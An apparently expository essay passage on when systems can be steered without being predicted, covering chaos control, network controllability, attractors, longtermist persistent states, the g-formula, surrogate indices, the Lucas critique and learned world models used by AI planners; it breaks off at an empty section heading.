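A count a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 14 years.

Suppose a warden wants the population to stay the same every year, and can change r slightly by adding or removing food. The one suitable size is about 0.744, at which the rule gives the same population the next year. Left alone, the population won't stay there, because each year multiplies any small error by about −1.9. A population that is 0.01 too high will be 0.019 too low next year and 0.036 too high the year after.

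Near this point, raising r by an amount δ raises next year's population by about 0.19δ. If this year's error is e, then

next error ≈ −1.9e + 0.19δ

so the warden can cancel the error by changing r by about ten times e. If the population is 0.01 too high, she sets r to 4.0 for a year. The error falls to about 0.0009, and after another correction it is below 0.00001.

This is the method that the physicists Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990. It works only near the target, so the warden first has to wait, as *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes. She leaves r at 3.9 until the population happens to come close enough for a permitted change to correct it. If she can change r by at most 0.05, the population has to come within 0.005 of the target, which could easily take a hundred years. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) shows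 the same wait in another chaotic system, which wandered for 86 steps before the controller caught it and held it in place with adjustments of less than 1%.

The warden needs very little causal knowledge. She has to know the target and roughly how the next error depends on the current one and on r. The error would still shrink if the factor of ten were anything from about 5 to 15. But like the dial controller, she has to know the direction of the effect, or her corrections will make the error grow.

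Liu and Barabási point out that she can estimate all this from the system's behaviour without knowing its equation, much as people learn to balance a stick on their palm without knowing Newton's laws. However, watching the population while r stays at 3.9 would show her only how errors grow, so she also has to observe the population when r changes to learn what effect the change has.

This control needs only small nudges, because the instability that ruins forecasts also amplifies the effect of each nudge. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and a controller can target any of them. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* has as its epigraph a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control."

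Small nudges can't hold the population at every level, though. To hold it at 0.5, the warden would have to cut r from 3.9 to 2. She also has to keep nudging, because if she stops when the error is 0.00001, it will pass 0.1 within about 15 years. As long as she continues, anyone can forecast the population a thousand years ahead, but only because she is controlling it.

### Choosing where to push

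A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Suppose one heating and cooling unit serves two rooms. If the rooms are identical and start at the same temperature, their temperatures will always match, whatever anyone does with the unit, so the system isn't controllable. If one room loses heat faster, some sequence of heating and cooling can bring the rooms to any two temperatures, at least for a moment.

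The warden can control a population that she couldn't have predicted, but people can't make the identical rooms differ, even though they can predict that the rooms will match.

In a cell or an economy, researchers often know which parts influence which, but not how strongly. In 1974 C.-T. Lin showed that this can be enough to determine whether a system is controllable, if the system is *linear*, meaning that influences add up in proportion to their causes. If a wiring diagram is controllable for one set of strengths, it is controllable for almost every other set, a property called *structural controllability*. The two rooms are an example, since control fails only if they lose heat at exactly the same rate.

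In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed how to work out how many separate control signals a network needs, and where. Their method marks as many arrows in the wiring diagram as possible, without letting two marked arrows start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node with no marked arrow pointing to it needs its own signal. In a chain of five nodes, all four arrows can be marked, so one signal at the start is enough. If one node points to four others, only one arrow can be marked, so the network needs four signals. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises their main finding, that the number of signals depends mostly on how connections are distributed among the nodes. Dense networks with evenly distributed connections need few signals.

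These answers depend on what one assumes about each node. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that if every node also influences itself, as a room's temperature does, the method requires only one signal, though it may have to feed into every node.

Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, object that wiring alone is a poor guide to what can be controlled when influences don't simply add up. They examined all 64 versions of a small on/off network, all with the same three connections. The network works like a switch and two lamps that update every second. The first lamp responds to the switch, and the second responds to both the switch and the first lamp. Someone operating the switch can produce every combination of on and off in only 8 of the 64 versions, although the wiring alone suggests this should be possible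 in all of them.

Suppose the first lamp copies the switch after a one-second delay. If the second lamp lights whenever the switch and the first lamp were both on a second earlier, the switch can't turn the second lamp on while the first is off, because whatever lights the second lamp also lights the first. If the second lamp instead lights when exactly one of the switch and the first lamp was on a second earlier, the causal arrows are the same, but every combination of the two lamps is possible.

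Larger models had the same problem. In a 12-variable model of the yeast cell cycle, the wiring method selected cell size as the only control point needed, but changing it made only about 2% of the possible states reachable on average.

As with the clinic's causal graph, someone who has only the wiring diagram can't be sure what any intervention will achieve. Even where structural controllability holds, it guarantees only that a suitable signal exists, and someone still has to find it.

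### Letting a system settle by itself

People who want to steer a system usually need to reach only some of its possible states. A doctor who wants to turn a diseased cell into a healthy one, for example, needs to reach a state that healthy cells already maintain. Such a state is an *attractor*, a state or cycle that a system moves towards by itself from many starting points. Those starting points make up its *basin of attraction*. Anyone who can push the system into the right basin can then leave it to reach the attractor by itself.

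Suppose genes A and B in a cell suppress each other. A's level changes at a rate of 4 / (1 + B²) − A, and B's level changes at a rate of 4 / (1 + A²) − B. The cell has two stable states, one with A at 3.73 and B at 0.27, and the other with the levels reversed. If a researcher holds A at 3.73, B falls to 0.27. When she stops holding A, both levels stay where they are because the low level of B keeps A high.

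A *feedback vertex set* is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every feedback loop in a network. In 2013 Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved that forcing those nodes to follow the values they have in one of the system's attractors makes the whole system approach that attractor, whatever equations govern it. The proof assumes that every variable has some decay that stops it from growing without limit.

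The theorem works because holding a node in every loop leaves the other nodes influencing each other in one direction only. The nodes that depend directly on the held ones settle first, then the nodes that depend on those, and so on through the network. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, add that one must also set any outside signals to their values in the target state, since those signals can determine which attractors exist.

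This method requires no forecast of the path and no equations, but it does require other knowledge:

- The wiring diagram must include every loop. Liu and Barabási cite an estimate that maps of human protein interactions cover less than 20% of the possible ones.
- The controller must know what values to hold the nodes at. In the two-gene cell, holding A anywhere above about 1.4 works. If the researcher holds it at 1, B settles at 2, and when she lets go, the cell moves to the wrong state.
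- The controller must be able to override those nodes, for example with a drug, without changing anything else that matters.

A researcher can get the target values by measuring a healthy cell, so observation is enough for that part. It wouldn't be enough if the target were a state nobody had ever seen.

Steering a system without knowing its equations can also mean controlling more variables than necessary. Zañudo and colleagues applied the method to a model of the genes that divide a fruit fly embryo into segments, and it required controlling 52 variables. Using the model's equations, they found that 16 were enough to reach the normal pattern. The method includes the other 36 because it has to work for any equations the model might have had.

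The choice of target matters even more. This method requires controlling only 1% to 18% of the nodes in gene networks, while structural controllability requires controlling 75% to 96%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two methods make different assumptions about the dynamics and about how people intervene. But part of the gap is presumably because structural controllability requires being able to reach any state, not just those the system can maintain by itself.

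### Lasting states and the far future

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best expected effects on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. Nobody can forecast events that far ahead, so the argument relies on *persistent states*, which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also lists human survival as a persistent state, and includes guiding the development of artificial superintelligence as another way to have a lasting effect.

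The essay *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains why steering toward a persistent state avoids long-range forecasting. The world could enter some of these states soon, so an action has to affect only the next few decades, after which the state would persist on its own. The researcher uses the same method with the two-gene cell.

The value of such an action depends heavily on how much future it protects. Another essay, *a critical analysis of the case for strong longtermism*, cites an estimate that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would reduce the chance of extinction this century by one in 300 billion. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $4,000, so the same money could save about 300,000 people now. The asteroid search would save about 330 lives in expectation if the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, their figure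 for a humanity that stays on Earth for about a million years, and more than three trillion if it holds 10²⁴, which they regard as a low estimate of the expected number.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how such effects fade. Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe this century. In any later year, an unrelated event might cancel the difference this made, for example if another catastrophe destroys humanity anyway. If the chance of such an event is s each year, the probability that the difference still exists after t years is about

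e^(−st)

and it lasts 1/s years on average. With s at 1%, it lasts a century on average and has less than a 0.01% chance of surviving for a thousand years. With s at 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average, and its chance of surviving for a thousand is 90%.

If each year of the future is worth the same, halving s doubles the total value of the action. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so each year's value grows with the cube of time. In a simple version of that model with no end date, halving s multiplies the total by 16. The result then depends mostly on the lowest values of s that one considers possible. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future may depend on small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

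The two main persistent states in his model also differ in what sustains them. Extinction lasts without anyone's help, but survival lasts only while people keep avoiding extinction, so in that respect it is more like the warden's population than the two-gene cell. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity could expect to survive for at least 87,000 years if natural disasters were the only threat, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.001% a year. But if human-caused risks total 0.1% a year, preventing one catastrophe extends survival by only about a thousand years on average.

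Even a state that lasts for ever is no use as a target unless someone knows which actions lead to it. If an action has probability p of moving the world into a better lasting state and probability q of moving it into a worse one, and the difference in value between the better or worse state and the present course is V, then its expected benefit is

(p − q) · V

A vast future makes V enormous, but it can't make p greater than q. A person steering the far future, like the warden, has to know the direction of an effect.

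*A critical analysis* raises two doubts about whether anyone knows this. The first is that random factors dilute an action's influence at every step of a long causal chain, so its distant effect is hard to estimate without a detailed causal model. The author accepts that persistent states largely answer this doubt, since the chain only has to reach the state. The second doubt is harder to answer. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economic models can fail when a government acts on them, because people change their behaviour in response to the new policy. Attempts to shape the future could backfire in the same way. For instance, leaders might use the promise of a better distant future to justify taking more power now.

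Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think an intervention is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their reply is convincing for asteroids, because physicists understand their orbits and searching for them doesn't make them more likely to hit the Earth. It is less convincing for attempts to shape political institutions, where people respond to what others are trying to do and there are few comparable cases to learn from.

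The warden can also correct a mistake the following year, and a researcher who holds a gene at the wrong level can try again with another cell. But a civilisation may enter a lasting state only once. Whoever tries to choose that state, like someone releasing a predator onto an untouched island, can't learn what the action does by repeating it.

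## How much causal structure a long-running policy needs

Doctors and central banks make similar decisions year after year and record what follows, unlike a civilisation choosing a lasting state. They have to choose sequences of actions and often wait years for the result. They can do this without a full model of the body or the economy, but they need to know more than what usually followed each action.

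### Treating a patient twice

Suppose doctors can treat a disease early and again a month later. Early treatment lowers the chance that a patient is severely ill at one month from 0.6 to 0.2, and has no other effect on survival. Among patients who get the later treatment, 60% of the severely ill survive and 90% of the others do. If everybody gets the later treatment, the survival rates are:

- Without early treatment: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 72%
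- With early treatment: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%

To make a fair comparison, an analyst might compare only patients who are equally ill. She would find that 60% of the severely ill and 90% of the others survive, whether or not they were treated early, so early treatment would seem useless. Her comparison hides its benefit, much as comparing patients with the same blood test result hid a drug's benefit in an earlier example.

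Ignoring severity doesn't work either. Suppose doctors give the later treatment to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of the others, and that without it, 40% of the severely ill and 90% of the others survive. Among patients who get both treatments, half are severely ill and 75% survive overall. Among patients who get neither, 27% are severely ill and 76% survive overall. The two treatments together seem to achieve nothing, although 84% of patients would survive if everybody got both and only 60% if nobody got either.

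Severity causes difficulty because it is both a result of the early treatment and a reason for the later one. HIV care used to have the same pattern. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes how, before 2016, doctors started treatment only once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, which influenced later decisions. In lecture slides from ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, the crude death rate for patients on the early HIV drug zidovudine was 3.6 times the rate for other patients, because doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients.

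James Robins published a solution in 1986, the *g-formula*. For an early treatment a and a later treatment b,

P(survival | do(a, b)) = Σ P(severity | a) · P(survival | a, severity, b)

where the sum runs over severe and not severe. In the earlier formula for a clinic with one treatment, the weights were how common each age was in the whole population. Here the weights depend on the early treatment, because severity does. Each further step adds another factor, for how the patient's condition responds to everything that came before.

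The formula also works for policies that depend on the patient's condition. If doctors treat everybody early and then treat only the severely ill again, survival is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%. This is the same survival rate as treating everybody twice, and four in five patients avoid the second treatment.

### Two treatments that do nothing

Comparing patients of equal severity can also make a useless treatment look harmful. Miguel Hernán and James Robins show this in their textbook *Causal Inference* with an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which neither of two treatments affects anyone's final health score. A coin toss decides who gets the first treatment. A month later, 40% of patients with a high CD4 count and 80% of those with a low count get the second.

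| Method | Average score with both | Average score with neither | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the count | 54.7 | 68 | −13.3 |
| Compare only patients with high counts | 76 | 84 | −8 |
| Compare only patients with low counts | 44 | 52 | −8 |
| g-formula | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first treatment raises CD4 counts, so only half of the people who get it have a low count a month later, compared with three-quarters of the rest. A patient whose count is low despite treatment therefore probably has a more damaged immune system than one whose count is low without it, and comparing these two patients makes the treatment look harmful. The g-formula avoids this by averaging over each group's own mix of counts. For treated patients, it weights 76 and 44 equally. For untreated patients, it gives 84 a weight of a quarter and 52 a weight of three-quarters. Both averages are 60.

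This example also shows what can go wrong when an agent plans many steps ahead. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually assumes a limited set of state variables summarises everything relevant in the past. A CD4 count doesn't summarise the relevant past here, because two patients with the same low count have different prospects depending on whether they had the first treatment.

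### What the g-formula requires

To use the g-formula on ordinary medical records, an analyst has to know or assume several things:

- She must know the order of events, so that she can tell which measurements the early treatment may have changed and which ones doctors may have used to choose the later treatment.
- At each decision, the records must contain enough of the patient's history that no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome among patients with the same history. Hernán and Robins call this *sequential exchangeability*.
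- For every history that the policy could lead to, some patients must have received the treatment that the policy prescribes next.
- The treatments in the records must be the same as the ones in the policy.

The g-formula requires causal knowledge about how doctors chose treatments, but much less about how the disease develops. An analyst can use it without knowing why the treatments work or what drives the disease. Nobody in the HIV trial measured damage to the immune system, although it affected both the CD4 count and the final score. This didn't matter, because the damage influenced treatment only through the count.

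An analyst can't confirm from the records that no hidden factor affected the doctors' choices, and so has to rely on expert knowledge. If researchers randomise treatment at every step, using only the recorded history to set the odds, the condition holds by design.

Policies that respond to the patient can require more causal knowledge than fixed plans do. Hernán and Robins imagine a scheduled clinic visit that nobody recorded and that affected both the first treatment and the measured CD4 count. If the count is only a marker of health and doesn't affect the outcome, an analyst can still work out what would happen if everybody got both treatments. But she can't evaluate the policy "treat again if the count is low", because she doesn't know how often the first treatment would lead to a low count.

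A series of 100 yes-or-no decisions allows 2¹⁰⁰ fixed plans, far more than there are patients, so analysts have to make simplifying assumptions. They might assume that only the total number of months of treatment matters. If that assumption is wrong, their estimate may be wrong even when the records contain every confounder.

### Judging a long-run result by a short-run one

Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by randomly assigning people to whole policies, but they would have to wait for the final outcome. Instead of waiting, they often use a *surrogate*, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run result.

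In the 1980s, doctors gave some people who had survived heart attacks drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, in the hope of preventing sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this on patients whose extra beats the drugs were able to suppress. It assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the deaths over an average of ten months for two of the drugs:

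| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on the placebo. According to a trial record from the Mayo Clinic, the researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and kept testing a third, moricizine, until excess deaths made them stop that too in 1991.

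CAST is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a short-run measure that normally goes with better results, but makes the long-run result worse. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference to survival. The extra deaths presumably came from something else the drugs did. In 1991 the researchers still didn't know what that was. They could stop using the drugs without knowing, but they would have needed to know more about the causes of death to predict the result without a trial.

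### When a surrogate works

Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many short-run measures into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-run outcome. Researchers first use historical records to learn how the outcome depends on the short-run measures and on people's characteristics. They then run a short experiment, predict each person's long-run outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

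*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to give the right answer:

1. In the experiment, nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they do. Randomisation ensures this.
2. Once we know someone's short-run measures and characteristics, knowing whether they got the treatment tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome. This is called *surrogacy*.
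3. The short-run measures predict the outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the historical records.

The early treatment illustrates this. Suppose that in the historical records, where every patient got the later treatment, 60% of severely ill patients survived and 90% of the others did. In a one-month trial, 20% of patients with early treatment are severely ill, compared with 60% of those without it. Without waiting for survival data from the trial, the index predicts survival of 84% with early treatment and 72% without it, the same as the g-formula gave.

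Suppose the early treatment also damages the heart, which lowers survival by 15 percentage points for everyone who gets it. The true survival rate with the treatment is then 69%, lower than the 72% without it, but the surrogate index still predicts 84%. The g-formula would give 69%, because it uses the survival of people who had the early treatment. The surrogate index saves time by assuming that the treatment has no such side effect.

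Surrogacy can also fail even when a treatment works entirely through the short-run measure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens if a hidden factor influences both the short-run and the long-run outcome. For example, people who love a streaming service may watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer. Each extra hour of viewing a week might then be associated with a two-percentage-point higher chance of staying, even if the extra viewing itself lowers that chance by one point because people get bored. A feature that adds two hours a week would seem to raise retention by four points while actually lowering it by two. Adding more short-run measures makes them more likely to capture all of the treatment's effects, but doesn't necessarily remove this confounding.

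Companies often use simpler surrogates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which uses the effect on a measure after about a week, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

A surrogate index can work well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared one with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on existing practice. This is only one case, and checking the index required waiting the full 18 months.

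### Knowing only what the decision depends on

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that policymakers often don't need to know every *structural parameter* (a number in the equations that describe how the parts of a system behave). They may need only certain combinations of these parameters.

Suppose a government wants to raise as much money as possible by taxing a monopolist. Customers will pay a price of a − bq if the firm sells q units. Each unit costs the firm c to make, plus a tax of t. The firm earns the most by selling

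q = (a − c − t) / 2b

so the government collects t(a − c − t) / 2b. This is highest when t = (a − c) / 2. To set the best tax, the government needs to know only the difference a − c. It doesn't need to know either number separately, or b.

A government may be able to learn from past taxes which tax on a firm's product would raise the most revenue. If the firm sold four units when the tax was 2 per unit, and three when it was 4, a straight line through those points gives sales of 5 − t/2 at a tax of t. Revenue is then highest at a tax of 5, and the government has found this without studying customers or costs. If the tax had always been 2, the sales records alone wouldn't have been enough. If the government wanted to cap the price instead, it would need to know the firm's costs to avoid setting the cap below them.

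How much causal structure a policymaker needs to know therefore depends on which policies she is considering and which ones people have already tried. This is similar to the result for agents with many goals. An agent that only has to set one tax needs to know much less than one that might have to set taxes, cap prices or break up the firm.

### People who adapt to the policy

The tax calculation assumes that the firm will respond to a new tax as it did to the old ones. This assumption often fails because people base their behaviour on the policy they expect. Lucas made this argument in 1976, and it is now known as the *Lucas critique*.

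Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a central bank usually keeps inflation at 2%, people expect 2%, and unemployment is 5%. In a year when inflation happens to be 4%, unemployment is 4%. An economist might conclude from these records that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. But once people realise that the bank is aiming for 6%, they expect it, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays higher than before.

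This failure would occur even without confounding. If the bank tossed a coin every year to choose between 1% and 3% inflation, people would still expect 2% on average, and the experiment would correctly show that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. But this is the effect of unexpected inflation, and people soon learn to expect the inflation that a permanent policy produces. So an agent can know the effect of every single action and still be wrong about the effect of a policy made up of those actions. Richens and Everitt's theorems are about agents that adapt to a changed environment, whereas here people change their expectations in response to the agent's policy.

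One response is to build a model from assumptions about what people want and how they decide, in the hope that neither will change with the policy. Economists estimate the model from past data and then use it to simulate a new policy. But the model may be wrong in ways that past data don't reveal.

### Replacing the model with measured surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) proves that for a large class of economic models, researchers can predict the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the model's equations. To do so, they need to measure the effects of enough different *policy shocks*, which are surprise departures from the existing rule. These include announcements that the central bank will depart from its rule at some later date.

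The idea is that people care about what interest rates will be, not why. If so, a new rule affects them in the same way as a set of announcements, all made today, that leads them to expect the same rates.

Suppose an oil shock hits an economy, and researchers want to know what would have happened if the central bank had kept interest rates unchanged. They have measured these effects, in percentage points:

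| Event | Rates this year | Rates next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the existing rule | +1 | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rate rise announced now for next year | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

To cancel the rate rises that follow the oil shock, the researchers subtract the whole second row and half of the third. Inflation would then have risen by 2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5 points this year and by 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 points next year.

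In 1995 Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed using only one kind of shock, with a new surprise every year. In this example, their method gives a 2.4-point rise in inflation this year instead of 2.5. It produces the right interest rates, but people in the first year still expect rates to rise in the second. One calculation in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) similarly uses a series of shocks to keep the interest rate on a chosen path.

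Researchers would need 40 different policy shocks to reproduce every possible path of interest rates over 40 quarters. Economists have measured only a few, so McKay and Wolf propose combining those to come as close as possible to the new rule.

McKay and Wolf tried this with two well-known series of shocks to American interest rates, one short-lived and one more gradual. They asked how the economy would have responded to a change in investment technology under several different rules. The two shocks could approximate most of the rules fairly well, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not a rule that keeps interest rates fixed. They also looked for the policy that would best keep output and average inflation close to their targets. Among the policies that the two shocks could reproduce, the best one was very close to what the central bank had actually done.

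### What has to be true for this to work

McKay and Wolf don't need to know how households and firms make decisions, but they make the strong assumption that policy affects those decisions only through the interest rates people expect. Like surrogacy, this assumption rules out other causal routes from the policy to the outcome. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that its method holds under a similar condition.

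McKay and Wolf's method fails if the central bank knows things about the economy that the public doesn't. A rate cut may lead people to conclude that a recession is coming, and how strongly they conclude this depends on the rule they think the bank is following. McKay and Wolf acknowledge this and give a 1972 model by Lucas as an example. Their method therefore answers the Lucas critique only for models in which people don't learn about the economy from the policy itself.

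Measuring the shocks raises a related problem. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that a policy surprise may predict later policy that it didn't cause. For example, a surprise rate rise may be followed by further rises that would have happened anyway, and researchers may then mistake the effects of those rises for effects of the surprise. McKay and Wolf's method partly avoids this because it compares whole paths of interest rates. But it could still go wrong if the surprise and the later rises were both responses to something else in the economy.

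The method also assumes that effects are proportional, so a rate rise twice as large has twice the effect, and a cut has the opposite effect to a rise. This may be reasonable for small changes around a stable average. McKay and Wolf warn that the method is poorly suited to policies that change the average itself, such as a new inflation target, so the central bank couldn't use it to predict what would happen if it aimed for 6% inflation instead of 2%. In some models, the same rule can also lead to more than one outcome, and the method finds one of them without showing that it is the one that would occur.

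These limits matter most for long-run policy. McKay and Wolf's results were fairly accurate partly because the change in investment technology had short-lived effects, so the analysis needed only short-lived interest rate changes. Analyzing a more lasting disturbance would require evidence about interest rate changes that people expect to last for years. Central banks often surprise people, but seldom with a commitment about rates ten years ahead, so researchers have little evidence of the effects of such a commitment.

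## What trained AI systems show about predicting and steering

Researchers can run a trained AI system through the same simulated task many times, whereas a central bank cannot repeat a ten-year commitment to test its model of the economy. Researchers can also measure how well the system predicts and compare its choices with the best ones available. Such experiments show that a system can predict very accurately and still act badly, but missing causal knowledge is only one of the reasons.

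### Accurate predictions from a wrong map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan, without a map. Given a start and a destination, the models proposed a legal turn almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to be flyovers across other streets.

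The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones and letting it continue. In one test, forcing detours 1% of the time cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random walks through the streets coped much better than one trained on the shortest routes, presumably because random walks include turns that efficient drivers avoid.

The first model may have failed because of poor memory, rather than for the more obvious reason that it didn't know where unusual turns lead. Each model had to work out its position from the list of turns so far, and even a driver with a perfect map would fail in the same way if she lost track of where she was.

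A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best matched the model's outputs made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

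A planet keeps to nearly the same ellipse, so one can predict its path by continuing the curve. Sending a probe to the planet requires knowledge of forces, because the probe's engines will take it off any recorded curve. Vafa and colleagues didn't ask the model to steer anything, so their experiment shows only that a system can predict orbits without the knowledge needed to steer a probe. The model may also have learned something closer to Newton's law that the extra training failed to bring out.

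### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system can learn how to discover causes without acting during training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023). They trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert working with small causal systems. In each recording, the expert set variables and observed the results, then chose interventions to maximize a target variable.

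In the tests, the agent could act for itself on systems whose causal structures the researchers had left out of the recordings. It ran its own experiments, then chose interventions that were close to the best possible and better than those chosen by simple rules based on correlation. Language models could do something similar after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings showed interventions and the agent made new ones during the test. It had learned by imitation a method for discovering effects, much like that of the doctor who tries both treatments in every new clinic. Recordings of people who never experiment presumably wouldn't have taught it that method.

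### Why a small average error can lead to a bad plan

Many AI systems plan with a learned simulator, usually called a world model. It compresses the current scene into a short code and predicts what the code will be after a given action. A planner tries many series of actions in the simulator and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Developers often judge the simulator by its average prediction error on recordings it wasn't trained on. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warns that a model can generate very realistic video and still be a poor basis for control.

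*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a robot has to push a block onto a mark, and its simulator was trained on recordings of skilled pushes.

| Plan | Predicted distance from the mark | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| A gentle push, like those in the recordings | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| A hard push on one corner, unlike any of them | 1 cm | 15 cm |

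The planner chooses the hard push and leaves the block 12 cm farther from the mark than necessary. The simulator might predict every recorded push perfectly, so more recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. A planner that compares hundreds of plans is also likely to pick one that looks best only because of an error like this.

You et al. prove that a planner's regret is at most twice the largest gap, g, between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. The chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. In the example, g is 14 cm, so the regret can't exceed 28 cm.

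They call a plan like the hard push a "hole". Underestimates of this kind can do harm, but so can overestimates. If the simulator predicted that the gentle push would miss by 20 cm, the planner would reject the best plan. Their own inequality allows for this, although they argue that only underestimates do harm.

The size of a prediction error can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a tiny error can change which of two nearly equal actions ranks higher, while a very large error may have no effect on the value of any plan. For example, a robot can be completely wrong about the colour of the wall without this affecting its plans for pushing a block.

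You et al. trained 12 models on two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing a T-shaped block. In the pushing task, three models trained by the same method had nearly the same prediction error, but their planners succeeded 78%, 84% and 92% of the time. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024. The correlation between success and accuracy on the states that the planner's own actions could reach was 0.62.

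However, every model in this experiment succeeded at least 78% of the time, and those three predicted about equally well. So the result shows that small differences in average error are a poor way to choose between models that already predict well, but not that a much worse predictor would plan as well.

### When the wrong action gives a better prediction

A simulator's errors can make a planner choose the wrong action, even when that action is close to the recorded ones. Suppose a robot's 5 cm push moved a block 5 cm, but the simulator overestimates the effect of every push by 0.2 cm. It predicts that the same push will move the block 5.2 cm and that a 4.8 cm push will move it 5 cm. A planner with a target of 5 cm will choose the shorter push, which won't move the block far enough.

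Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, searched for such cases in four simulated tasks. They kept the recorded start and result fixed and looked for a nearby action that gave a lower prediction error than the recorded one. Any slightly inaccurate simulator has some such alternatives, but they remained common when the researchers searched farther from the original action, and carrying them out then led to larger misses on average.

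Their remedy, called action-consequence alignment or ACA, adds a penalty during training when these alternatives get lower errors than the recorded actions. They applied it to two existing methods. LeWM trains a simulator to predict while keeping the codes for different scenes spread out. SMWM trains it to predict and also to work out which action connects two scenes. The planners' success rates, with the stricter scoring for the room and cube tasks, were:

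| Simulator | Two rooms | Robot arm | T-shaped block | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Trained only to predict | 2% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| LeWM | 74% | 67% | 81% | 31% |
| LeWM with ACA | 79% | 72% | 83% | 34% |
| SMWM | 82% | 66% | 81% | 66% |
| SMWM with ACA | 96% | 71% | 84% | 72% |

Choosing actions with the simulator trained only to predict worked no better than choosing them at random. The simulator had presumably learned to give every scene the same code. A model that predicts its own codes can get a perfect score this way, but its predictions then contain no information about the world.

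In the cube task, SMWM did about twice as well as LeWM, which suggests that it helps to train a simulator on what distinguishes one action from another. ACA's gains are mostly smaller. Some of them may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues chose two extra settings separately for each task and scoring rule but left the original methods at their published settings. They also measured variation by rerunning the planner on the same trained models, so it isn't clear how much the results would change with retraining.

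### When causal structure helps

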